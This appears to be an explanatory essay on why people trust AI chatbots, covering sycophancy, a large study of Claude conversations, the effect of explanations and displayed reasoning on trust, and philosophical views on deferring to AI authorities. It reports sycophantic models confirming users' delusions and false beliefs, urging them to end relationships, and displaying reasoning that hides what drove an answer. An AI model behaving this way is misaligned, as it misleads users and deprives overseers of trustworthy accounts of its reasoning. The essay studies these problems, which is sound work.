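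An AI doesn't have to pass as human to be believed. This is mildly reassuring, because it means people pay attention to the advice itself. But advice usually seems intuitive when it fits what the listener already thinks. An AI with more knowledge than its users will sometimes have to tell them things that sound wrong, and people who believe whatever feels right will ignore the answers that could have taught them the most. They will also accept bad advice that matches their expectations. A company could therefore increase trust in its chatbot by making the answers more intuitive without making them more accurate.

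### When other sources disappoint

Some people may turn to AI because they no longer trust other sources. The Reuters Institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026) reports that trust in news is at its lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets surveyed, while weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent.

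People may come to rely on AI partly because they feel ignored elsewhere. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2024 survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in which 69 percent of people who felt they had a say in what their government does reported high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22 percent of those who felt they had no say. A chatbot responds to everyone immediately, even when it can't fix the problem they are complaining about.

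This explanation works better for politicians than for other sources. Participants in the Global Dialogues still trusted doctors and research institutions more than chatbots, so they hadn't given up on experts. Disappointment with journalists also doesn't seem to be enough to make people trust chatbots about the news, since fewer people trust chatbots' answers than trust the news. The British adults who asked a chatbot instead of a doctor may have had nothing against doctors and just been unable to get an appointment.

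People can also trust chatbots more than politicians without trusting either very much, as when someone rates her representative two out of ten and her chatbot four. According to Collective Intelligence Project figures, only 37 percent of participants in the Global Dialogues thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, well below the share who said they trusted chatbots. Losing faith in one source is also no evidence that another is reliable. A reader who was misled by a newspaper about a war has reason to doubt the newspaper, but she has learned nothing about how accurate a chatbot is about the war.

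### Being told that you are right

Besides giving users new beliefs, a chatbot can repeat back the ones they already hold. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, and the usual way of training chatbots encourages this. Companies ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second program, called a preference model, to predict their choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that the preference model scores its answers highly. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

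Users seem to like conversations that could distort their views. Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting what users believed, valued or did got more thumbs up than average. They also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes scored the riskier response higher. Users who rate replies aren't a random sample, so the first result is only suggestive, but the second is consistent with it.

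Users gave their conversations below-average ratings when they appeared to have acted on Claude's advice about their values or personal decisions and it had gone badly. According to Anthropic, ratings stayed favorable among users who had apparently come to believe something false and acted on it. This makes sense, because a person with a false belief thinks she has learned something and, unlike a person who regrets sending a message, doesn't know that anything went wrong.

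Sycophancy can produce an unusual kind of dependence. Hardwig's patient believes her cardiologist because he knows something she doesn't. When a sycophantic chatbot rewords a user's own opinion and agrees with it, she may mistake the reply for a second opinion.

That opinion may be very weak evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her sister is angry with her, and she tells the chatbot she suspects it. An honest adviser might agree with her 90 percent of the time when she is right and 30 percent of the time when she is wrong, so the adviser's agreement should raise her confidence to 75 percent. A sycophantic chatbot might agree 95 percent of the time when she is right and 90 percent of the time when she is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence only to about 51 percent, even if it uses the same words as the adviser.

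In the Global Dialogues, 44.5 percent of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to an AI, and only 4.8 percent felt less certain. The Collective Intelligence Project finds this concerning, but these figures don't measure how much of the added confidence was justified. Somebody who asks a chatbot whether the earth is warming and gets a good explanation should become more certain. But an honest source that knew more than its users would presumably change their minds fairly often, and it is hard to see how those who felt more certain would then outnumber those who felt less certain by nine to one, unless most people had been right to begin with.

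Anthropic says that newer models are still sycophantic, though less so than older ones. It also says that sycophancy can't explain everything that goes wrong, because many users ask to be told what to think. Someone who types "tell me what to do" wants a decision rather than agreement, and a chatbot that never flattered her could still make that decision for her.

### What 1.5 million conversations can and can't tell us

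Surveys only record what people say about themselves. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, instead studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small version of Claude removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable version, rated each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Another step grouped similar conversations and summarized them without quoting anyone.

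Severe risk was rare. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations (about one in 1,300) for beliefs, about one in 2,100 for value judgments, and about one in 6,000 for actions. For beliefs, "severe" includes confirming a delusion or providing invented information. If a large chatbot handled a hundred million conversations a day, the paper's illustrative figure, about 76,000 of them would still involve severe risk to beliefs.

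About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", wrote messages for users to send and told them to end relationships. In some of the worst cases it confirmed, sometimes in capital letters, users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them.

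In conversations that risked distorting beliefs, users most often asked Claude for confirmation, got it and built on it. Claude agreed with users' claims far more often than it made up claims of its own. The next most common problem was false precision, such as giving someone a definite answer about what another person was secretly thinking. Users rarely objected, and hardly any of these conversations involved Claude pressing its opinions on reluctant people.

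The researchers also looked for people who treated Claude as an authority over them, and found severe cases in about one in 3,900 conversations. Some users called it "Master" or "Daddy", asked its permission for routine decisions or told it that they submitted to its judgment. These are the most alarming examples in the study, but they aren't a good measure of how many people let a chatbot think for them. Some of the conversations were role-play, and the model also wrongly flagged a fair number in which the user played the master and Claude played the servant.

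On this measure, moderate cases were rarer than severe ones, at about one in 8,500, although they were more common on every other measure. If the severe cases were simply the far end of a range that starts with ordinary respect for a knowledgeable source, moderate cases should be more common here too. This is further evidence that the severe cases may be mostly a separate activity, which some people enjoy and which has little to do with what they believe about the world.

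The study by Sharma and colleagues mostly measures the potential for harm. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls which drugs her patient can get and much of what he understands about his own body, so she could easily mislead him, but most patients are better off for having gone. Similarly, when a user asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulating her and Claude says that he is, she may come to believe something false. But Claude may also be right, and the model rating the conversation has only her account to go on.

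The researchers looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying that she regretted sending a message Claude wrote. They found signs of harm to users' actions in 0.018 percent of conversations and to their beliefs in 0.048 percent. People had ended relationships and confronted supposed conspirators. The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't go back and say so.

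The ratings could also overstate how common severe cases are. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a single level separates "moderate" from "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that even a low error rate could distort the count. The model found them in one in 1,300 conversations. If it wrongly gave a severe rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, more than half of the cases it found would be mistakes.

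The study could also miss the most ordinary kind of dependence. Someone might ask Claude why the First World War broke out, get a confident but subtly wrong answer, and believe it. She wouldn't have called Claude "Master" or regretted anything, so the conversation would get a bad rating only if Claude Opus 4.5 detected the mistake. A model from the same family may well make the same mistake.

In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 around that time, but the researchers don't know whether the new models contributed to the increase. People might have started trusting Claude with more personal problems. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have had fewer to complain about, which would make personal conversations a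 larger share of the ones they rated.

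## What do explanations do to trust?

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. Someone who asks why the First World War broke out will get several paragraphs of explanation, which do a lot to convince her. They may give her evidence that the answer is right, if explanations of true answers tend to look better to her than explanations of false ones. Or they may only make her feel that she understands. She probably can't tell which has happened, so researchers test whether explanations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

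### Why people stop asking

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that people treat a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have looked into something enough. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so everyone needs a quick way to decide when to stop. People keep going while a subject feels confusing and move on once it feels clear.

Relying on a feeling of ease is often sensible, because a subject that feels easy is often one we have a lot of experience with. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, which found that ease is a useful guide to truth when most of the claims people come across are true. But ease can have other causes. For example, people are more likely to believe a sentence in a legible font.

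People who understand a subject can sort new cases quickly, see how facts connect and explain them to others. A conspiracy theory gives its believers the same experience. A man who thinks a secret group runs the newspapers can explain any headline in seconds, including one that denies the group exists. Nguyen quotes a Flat Earth filmmaker who said his theory made the universe feel "more manageable". Someone who wants others to accept a false theory can therefore try to produce this feeling of clarity directly.

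Dishonest explainers have an advantage because they can pick the most satisfying account, whether or not it is true. That account only has to satisfy people before they investigate long enough to find its flaws.

Nguyen thinks the same thing can happen without anyone intending it. A good pastry shop is a bad environment for somebody trying to eat healthily, even though the baker means no harm. Chatbots could likewise lead users to stop thinking, even if nobody at the company wants that. Companies train them partly on which answers people prefer, which is also how they become sycophantic, and people may well prefer answers that feel clear.

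Clarity also affects how people see the source. Nguyen points out that we judge experts partly by how well they communicate, so a clear speaker can seem more expert than she is. Someone who finds a chatbot's explanation of interest rates clear may also put more trust in its answer to the next question.

His remedy is to become suspicious of ideas that are too easy and pleasant to accept, as many people have with snacks that are too delicious. I doubt this would work well by itself. Good teachers are clear too, and a student who distrusted clarity would reject some of the best explanations along with the worst. The suspicion makes more sense as a reminder to check claims that people are able to check.

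Nguyen calls his central claim a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

### How does a zipper work?

People seem to be bad at judging how much they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known evidence, a set of experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. They asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Each person then had to write a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, and afterwards people rated their understanding lower.

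Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand things, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of how things work more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that this may be because people confuse being able to use something, such as a zipper, with knowing how it works.

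The cause of the drop in ratings is less clear. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. So at least some of the drop may come from people feeling humbler in general, rather than from finding a specific gap in their knowledge of zippers.

These experiments also concern what people thought they already knew. A chatbot's user has just read an explanation, which could make the illusion worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* says that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding of something when somebody explains it to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may think they know things they could easily ask an AI, and that they could mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they believe its source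 is an authority. Both are reasonable guesses about chatbots rather than measurements.

Anyone can try a version of the zipper test by closing the chatbot and writing down its explanation from memory. This can reveal gaps in their understanding, but it doesn't check whether the explanation is true.

### What the model knows and what the user hears

Language models have some information about when they are likely to be wrong. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and answers with higher probabilities are right more often. Users normally see only the prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information reaches them.

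In one study, people saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Their judgments were scored by how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models' own probabilities scored 75 to 78 percent, but people who read the explanations scored only about 59 or 60. Most of the information the models' probabilities held about which answers were right was missing from the explanations, or at least people couldn't find it there.

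On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. I put less weight on this result because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. A person used to a chatbot that is usually right would look overconfident on a set like that. The models were also old ones: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o-mini.

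In a second set of experiments, the researchers changed the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the scale where guessing scores 50, people scored 54 with long explanations and 57 when they saw only a single sentence with the answer and the model's confidence in it.

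The researchers also varied how confident the explanations sounded, and people trusted an answer less when the explanation expressed uncertainty. The obvious improvement is to make the wording match the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting the judgments people had made when the two happened to match. In those cases, people were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. The researchers did not train a model to match its wording to its confidence, although their university, UC Irvine (2025), announced that models can be trained to give explanations that let users gauge uncertainty.

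Participants were no better at answering the questions themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answer was right 39 percent of the time on the same questions. This makes sense, because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you what the right one is. Knowing about the doubt could still be very useful to a patient deciding whether to call a doctor.

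Stated uncertainty only helps if it is accurate, though. People in these experiments believed "I am sure" whether or not the model's confidence was justified. A company could make people trust its chatbot more just by having it sound sure of everything.

### Good reasons for wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared the effects of explanations and source links. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. They also showed everyone an AI's answer to each question, which was sometimes wrong. To get the explanations, the researchers had asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced an explanation for both.

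People rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from one to seven. When responses had no links, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51.

Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 78 percent. It also raised agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 83 percent. (People agreed more with the wrong answers to begin with because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

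Explanations also made people much less curious. When the AI gave a right answer with no explanation or links, 71 percent of people wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28 percent when it gave an explanation. For wrong answers, the share fell from 65 to 28 percent. This is close to what Nguyen's hypothesis predicts. Having no more questions is fine after a good explanation, but people were just as unlikely to have one after explanations of wrong answers.

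Links did better. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 73 percent and cut agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 68 percent, even though people clicked on them only about 28 percent of the time. Forty-five participants wrote that they had disagreed with the AI when the sources contradicted it. But when a wrong answer came with both links and an explanation, average agreement rose back to 77 percent, and people clicked on the links slightly less often.

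These conditions favored links, because the questions had settled answers and the researchers found the sources real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links would help less with a question like what caused the First World War, because historians disagree and the chatbot would be choosing which of them to cite. People may also click less when nobody is paying them to answer questions. Lack and colleagues cite research finding that fewer than 1 percent of searchers clicked a link to check Google's AI-written search summaries.

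Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. But three explanations is a small sample, and the researchers didn't add the contradictions themselves, so those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

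If the finding holds up, it is slightly worrying. Better models will presumably contradict themselves less, so users could lose this clue well before the models stop making mistakes.

### Is the displayed reasoning what really happened?

Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They produce text in small pieces, each of which depends on what they have already written, so writing out intermediate steps helps them much as scratch paper helps a person do long division. This tends to make their final answers more accurate. Companies often show users only a summary of the reasoning, or just a label such as "analysing".

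The reasoning a model displays may not be a record of how it reached its answer, even though it looks like one. The text shows only what the model's internal calculations produce, not the calculations themselves. If training mainly rewards right answers, the displayed steps have to be useful to the model but don't have to describe accurately what it is doing. A summary of those steps can leave out still more.

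Researchers call displayed reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. One way to test this is to add a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the hint makes the model switch from B to C, but its displayed reasoning argues for C without mentioning the professor, the reasoning is unfaithful because it omits what changed the answer.

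Lack and colleagues report that several studies from 2025, including one by Anthropic, found that the reasoning a model displays is not always faithful to how it reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite further research from 2025 and 2026, much of it their own, which found that the correctness of the steps was only loosely connected to the correctness of the answer. Models could even reach correct answers through intermediate text that had no meaning to a reader.

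Reasoning that is "not always faithful" could leave out something important one time in fifty or half the time. It would still be a good guide to what the model was doing in the first case, but a poor one in the second.

How much faithfulness matters also depends on what the reader wants the reasoning for. A mathematician may guess that a theorem is true and only later find a proof. Anyone who can follow the proof can check it, even though it isn't how she came to believe the theorem. In the same way, a model's stated reasoning can be a good argument even if it isn't how the model reached its answer. But a reader who can't follow the argument may see forty careful-seeming steps and conclude that the model was careful, which follows only if the model actually took those steps. So faithfulness matters most to the people who are least able to judge the argument.

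Lack and colleagues argue that displayed reasoning encourages these people to defer to the model. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make it sound like a person thinking, and so like something that could think for them. Lack and colleagues don't claim that this is enough. Everyone you know can think, but you would ask few of them to calculate a drug dose. Users must also believe that the model knows more than they do, and decades of publicity about machines outperforming people have encouraged that belief.

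The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, and some of the evidence it cites is only loosely related. For instance, its claim that even random explanations may create trust is based on a study of citations rather than explanations. In more relevant research, clinicians saw a program's recommendations with explanations, some of which conflicted with known medical facts. A few of the clinicians concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

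Lack and colleagues want AI companies and teachers to discourage people from asking models for their reasons. That seems too strong. A programmer who asks why a model changed a line of her code can often check the reason it gives, and she would be worse off without it. Their argument is stronger for people who can't check anything. They also point out that even a perfectly faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer might convince people that the answer is right.

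### Testing displayed reasoning on people

Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Each person saw eight problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which answers were right. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

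| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| A summary of the displayed reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The full displayed reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

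In the paper, people who saw displayed reasoning judged 60 percent of answers correctly, the same as people who saw two-sided arguments, while people who saw no explanation judged 54 percent correctly. Compared with the group that saw no explanation, those who saw displayed reasoning accepted many more of the right answers and accepted wrong answers no more often. These results are more favorable to displayed reasoning than the paper's abstract, which says that displayed reasoning and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell the difference.

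Many of these differences could be luck because each group had so few people. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments, which fits the idea behind debates between models, that people judge better when they hear the other side. But each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so a seven-point difference is weak evidence.

After each problem, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83 percent of the time for the one-sided arguments and 57 percent of the time for the full displayed reasoning. The displayed reasoning at least came from the model that gave the answer, but a different model wrote the one-sided arguments afterward, so those arguments couldn't have described how the first model reached its answer.

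People accepted the answer 87 percent of the time when they found the displayed reasoning helpful, and 36 percent of the time when they didn't. By calculation from the paper's figures, about 55 percent of the answers in the first group were right, compared with about 44 percent in the second. The feeling of having understood was therefore a weak sign that an answer was right, and people relied on it too heavily.

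### When does being convinced track the truth?

An explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if the reader would have found an explanation of a wrong answer less convincing. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people thought explanations of right and wrong answers were equally good. In the study by Palod and colleagues, explanations seem to have helped somewhat, possibly because people who had studied some physics could spot odd-looking steps.

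The difference is large only if wrong answers come with flaws the reader can notice, such as a contradiction, a source that doesn't support the claim, or an admission of doubt. If a company trains its model to be convincing and readers can't check its claims, the model may get better at defending right and wrong answers alike. Readers would then accept more of both, and finding an answer convincing would be weaker evidence that it's right.

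In that case, people could still end up with mostly true beliefs if the model were usually right. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time, and its user accepts 75 percent of its right answers and 54 percent of its wrong ones, like the people who saw the full displayed reasoning. About 96 percent of the answers she accepts will be true, so judging the explanations barely improves on the model's own accuracy. But she will also reject a quarter of the right answers, so she will judge only about 74 percent of all the answers correctly. She would judge 95 percent correctly if she accepted every answer without reading the explanations.

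In practice, she would probably accept more answers from a model she knew to be that reliable. But she could know its reliability only by testing its answers, and nobody has a test for explanations of the causes of the First World War.

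## When should you defer to a better-informed source?

If someone knew that an AI system was right 95 percent of the time and that she was right much less often, she would seem to do best by accepting whatever it told her. Many people would be reluctant to do that, because they might know something the system doesn't and would like some say over what they believe. Philosophers debated whether to defer to human experts in this way well before chatbots existed, and some have recently applied the arguments to AI.

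### Can an AI system be an authority?

On the usual definition, an AI system can't be an epistemic authority, because it probably has no beliefs and no intention of telling anyone anything. The philosopher Rico Hauswald proposes changing the definition. According to Bell, Hauswald counts something as an authority if facts about it are strong enough evidence for people to believe a claim. A program that reads chest scans could then be an authority on pneumonia because of what it does for doctors, whether or not it has beliefs or intentions.

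Bell objects that this definition is too broad. Tree rings are an excellent sign of a tree's age, so Hauswald would have to call them an authority on it. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) gives a narrower definition, which Lange adopts for AI. For Jäger, a source is an authority for you if you correctly believe that it is much better placed than you are, that this makes it able to help you find out what you want to know, and that it is prepared to do so. This excludes tree rings but arguably includes a chatbot, which a company has built to answer questions. Because the source must be much better placed, Jäger wouldn't normally call one that is right 80 percent of the time an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time.

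Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate it is, because expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities, and AI systems have neither. But they think a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a "hybrid" with it that is both an expert and an authority. Any duty to defer would then be to this hybrid. *New Publication*, the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's announcement of the paper, adds that AI alone can have at most weak authority in certain contexts.

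It's not clear why a patient who wants the right diagnosis should care whether an AI system understands anything. Having a doctor review the system's answers may also make them less accurate, because she may change ones that were right. The two are more accurate together than the system alone only if her changes fix more errors than they introduce.

Philosophers also disagree about whether AI is more like a human expert or a scientific instrument. Some argue that a layperson may trust an AI system in the same way she trusts an expert, because she can't follow the thinking of either. Boisseau (2026, listed on PhilPeople) rejects this analogy. She denies that a shared lack of transparency makes the two "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of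 authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They suggest that AI may be unusual in being both an instrument and an expert.

Chatbots are fairly similar to measuring instruments. A researcher can put ten thousand questions to a chatbot overnight and score the answers, as she might test a new thermometer, whereas a cardiologist wouldn't agree to such a test. But unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions.

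Testing might not be enough, though. Duede, who writes about how scientists use deep learning (the technique behind today's language models), argues that past success can't by itself justify believing that a model is reliable, whether that means the success of deep learning in general or the model's own results on data it wasn't trained on. His claim seems too strong, because people had good reason to take aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But it is a reasonable warning about questions unlike those in the test.

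None of these definitions helps a user decide which answers to accept. Bell similarly objects that Hauswald's definition doesn't help someone choose between two AI systems on a subject she knows nothing about. Lack and colleagues offer a more practical standard. They think a technology can be a legitimate authority for a particular task when people understand well enough what it can and can't do. Accountability is a separate question, and a source can be reliable even if no one can hold it accountable.

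### Should an authority's answer replace your own reasons?

If a source does qualify, Zagzebski holds that its answer should replace your own reasons on the question, a view called preemption. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that she took the idea from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. In Raz's best-known example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator and agree to do what she decides. They would miss the point of having an arbitrator if they just added her decision to the reasons they had already been arguing about.

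Zagzebski thinks belief works in much the same way. Say a woman has a rash and suspects an allergy because she recently changed her soap. Her dermatologist, who knows about the soap, says it is a fungal infection. Zagzebski thinks the woman should now believe it is an infection because the dermatologist believes it, and she should stop treating the change of soap as evidence of an allergy. The dermatologist has already considered the soap and knows better than she does how much it matters.

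The main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The authority is right more often than you are on questions of this kind.
2. If you always adopt its answer, you will be right as often as it is.
3. If you weigh its answer against your own reasons, you will sometimes end up rejecting it. In those cases you will be following the less reliable judge.
4. So weighing will make you right less often, or at best make no difference.

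Lange finds the argument especially tempting for AI because some systems are very accurate in narrow fields and don't get tired. He adds that they work without social or economic pressures. This may be true of a program that reads scans, but it's harder to believe about a chatbot trained on what users like by a company that wants them to come back.

*Facing Epistemic Authorities* (Thomas Grundmann, 2021) argues that people should typically defer to experts without using any of their own reasons about the subject. Grundmann blames the Enlightenment ideal of thinking critically about everything for undermining trust in experts and helping conspiracy theories spread. He has a point about somebody who spends a weekend reading about vaccines and concludes that the immunologists are wrong. People often praise this as thinking for oneself, but she would have been better off deferring to the immunologists.

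### The case against replacing them

Lange discusses three standard objections to preemption, and thinks AI makes all of them worse.

A better-informed source may still have missed something. A patient might remember a bad reaction to penicillin that isn't in her records, and it would be absurd for her to ignore this just because her doctor knows more about penicillin. She would probably tell a human doctor. Lange worries that people will assume a very successful AI system has already considered their reasons, and so defer to it more completely than to a person whose limits are easier to see.

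The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also objects that preemption can keep people loyal to corrupt or irrational communities. For example, a woman might grow up in a village that trusts a quack healer. He says his herbs cure fevers, but her uncle took them and got worse. If the healer's word replaces her own reasons about the herbs, she has to disregard what happened to her uncle.

A defender of preemption can answer that the healer was never a real authority, so she had no duty to defer to him. This is true, but it doesn't help her much, because she believes he is one. A better answer is that she may still use evidence about whether he is reliable, even if she sets aside her own reasons about herbs. But her uncle's fever is both evidence about the healer's reliability and a reason about herbs. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) notes a similar tension between using evidence to identify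 an authority and then believing something on that authority's word.

Lange expects this kind of trap to be harder to escape with AI because AI systems can shape what people see without their noticing, and because they lack the hesitation and obvious inconsistencies that reveal a bad human expert. A program that returns only a diagnosis does lack these signs. Chatbots sometimes hesitate and contradict themselves, though users don't always notice.

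Finally, someone who defers may lose good grounds of her own. A student who has worked through the proof of a theorem has an excellent reason to believe it. If she then learns that her professor believes it too, it would be strange for his word to replace the proof. If it did, she would believe the same thing on worse grounds, and she would have nothing to fall back on if he turned out to be a fraud. Lange's example is a doctor who gives up her own medical reasoning for the verdict of a program that provides no reasons.

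How bad this is depends on what authorities are for. *The social fabric of understanding*, which Jäger co-wrote, argues that authorities can help people understand things, whereas most philosophers have concentrated on how they pass on true beliefs or knowledge. If helping people understand is part of the job, an authority who leaves the student with fewer reasons than she started with has done it badly. A preemptionist could reply that the student needn't forget the proof. She can still teach it and use it to prove other things, so long as it doesn't affect whether she believes the theorem. This avoids most of the damage, but a preemptionist who says it accepts that the student's own reasons are worth keeping.

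Critics of preemption often prefer the total evidence view, on which you weigh the authority's answer together with everything else you know. That answer may carry so much weight that your own reasons almost never change the conclusion. But they still count, so the patient can use her memory of penicillin and the student can keep her proof. The danger is that people overrate their own reasons, like the weekend vaccine researcher, who also believes she is weighing all the evidence.

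### Lange's four conditions

Lange himself proposes a total evidence view for AI, which he turns into a rule. The user defers unless at least one of four conditions holds, in which case she withholds deference or reconsiders it.

Even preemptionists need to allow people to reject an authority's claim when the authority is badly wrong. Jäger repeats an example of Zagzebski's in which a doctor whose advice has always been sensible tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. According to Jäger, Grundmann thinks a layperson can reject such a claim without using any medical knowledge. She might notice that other authorities disagree, that the doctor has made a logical mistake, or that the claim implies something false in another field.

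| When Lange would withhold or reconsider deference | Could a preemptionist agree? |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the field in which the system has proved itself | Yes, because a source is an authority only in its own field |
| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | Yes, because this is evidence that it isn't an authority |
| A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees | Yes, Grundmann makes much the same exception |
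| The user has independent reasons the system plausibly hasn't considered | Not on a strict version, if they are reasons about the question itself |

So the disagreement is about the last row. Suppose a program reports a likely tumor on a chest scan, but the doctor knows from the patient's history, which the program never received, that an earlier operation left a scar in that spot. Lange would let the doctor use what she knows about the scar. Grundmann's view seems to forbid it, because the scar is a reason about the subject on which the program is the authority.

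But a preemptionist can easily agree with Lange here by saying that the program is an authority on what scans show, not on what is wrong with a patient whose history it hasn't seen. The scar then falls under the first row. A preemptionist could treat almost any evidence that a system has missed this way, by describing the system's field narrowly enough.

Lange's rule also involves less weighing than the name "total evidence" suggests. On an ordinary total evidence view, the user's reasons always count for something, even when they are too weak to change her mind. Under Lange's rule, they count only if one of the four conditions holds. Lange would therefore agree with a preemptionist that a doctor should defer to the program if she has a vague feeling that it is wrong but no information it lacks.

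In practice, Lange's rule and preemption with sensible exceptions would have people accept and reject nearly the same answers. The remaining difference is that Lange wants the user to keep considering her own reasons after she defers, so that she stays alert enough to notice when a condition applies. He also treats this as an argument for human oversight that doesn't depend on ethics, since someone has to notice when the system is outside its field or has missed something. The argument works only if the overseer is good at noticing these problems.

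Chatbots make the fourth condition easier to handle in one respect, because a user who thinks the system has missed a fact can type it in, as Lange suggests. But a sycophantic chatbot may abandon a correct answer just because she seems to want a different one. She would probably learn more by starting a new conversation and including the fact without revealing which answer she prefers.

Lange thinks few current AI systems deserve default deference. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, ongoing checks, and some way for users to tell when one of the conditions applies. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close. A general chatbot would often fail the first condition, since nobody has validated it on most of the questions people ask it. Someone who follows his rule would have no default duty to believe a chatbot about the outbreak of the First World War.

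### What happens when you disagree

Some arithmetic helps to show what is at stake between replacing your reasons and weighing them. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95 percent of the time, while its user is right 65 percent of the time. Yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and the two make their mistakes independently, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the user is wrong. Over 10,000 questions, we should expect this:

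| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 6,175 | 3,325 |
| **AI wrong** | 325 | 175 |

When both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so they agree on 6,350 questions. The AI is right on 6,175 of those (97 percent) and on 3,325 of the 3,650 where they disagree (91 percent).

The user should therefore accept the AI's answer even when she disagrees. If she sticks to her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy falls from 95 percent to 80, as the track-record argument predicts. She corrects about 160 of the AI's errors but replaces about 1,660 right answers with wrong ones. She may well not notice the loss, since each time she overrides the AI she will feel that she has used her judgment.

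The total evidence view also gets something right. A user who replaces her own reasons with the AI's will be 95 percent confident in every answer. A user who also takes her own view into account will accept the same answers, but she will be 97 percent confident when she agrees with the AI and 91 percent confident when she doesn't. The AI is about three times as likely to be wrong when she disagrees. If the question is whether she needs an operation, that could easily be a good enough reason to see another doctor first.

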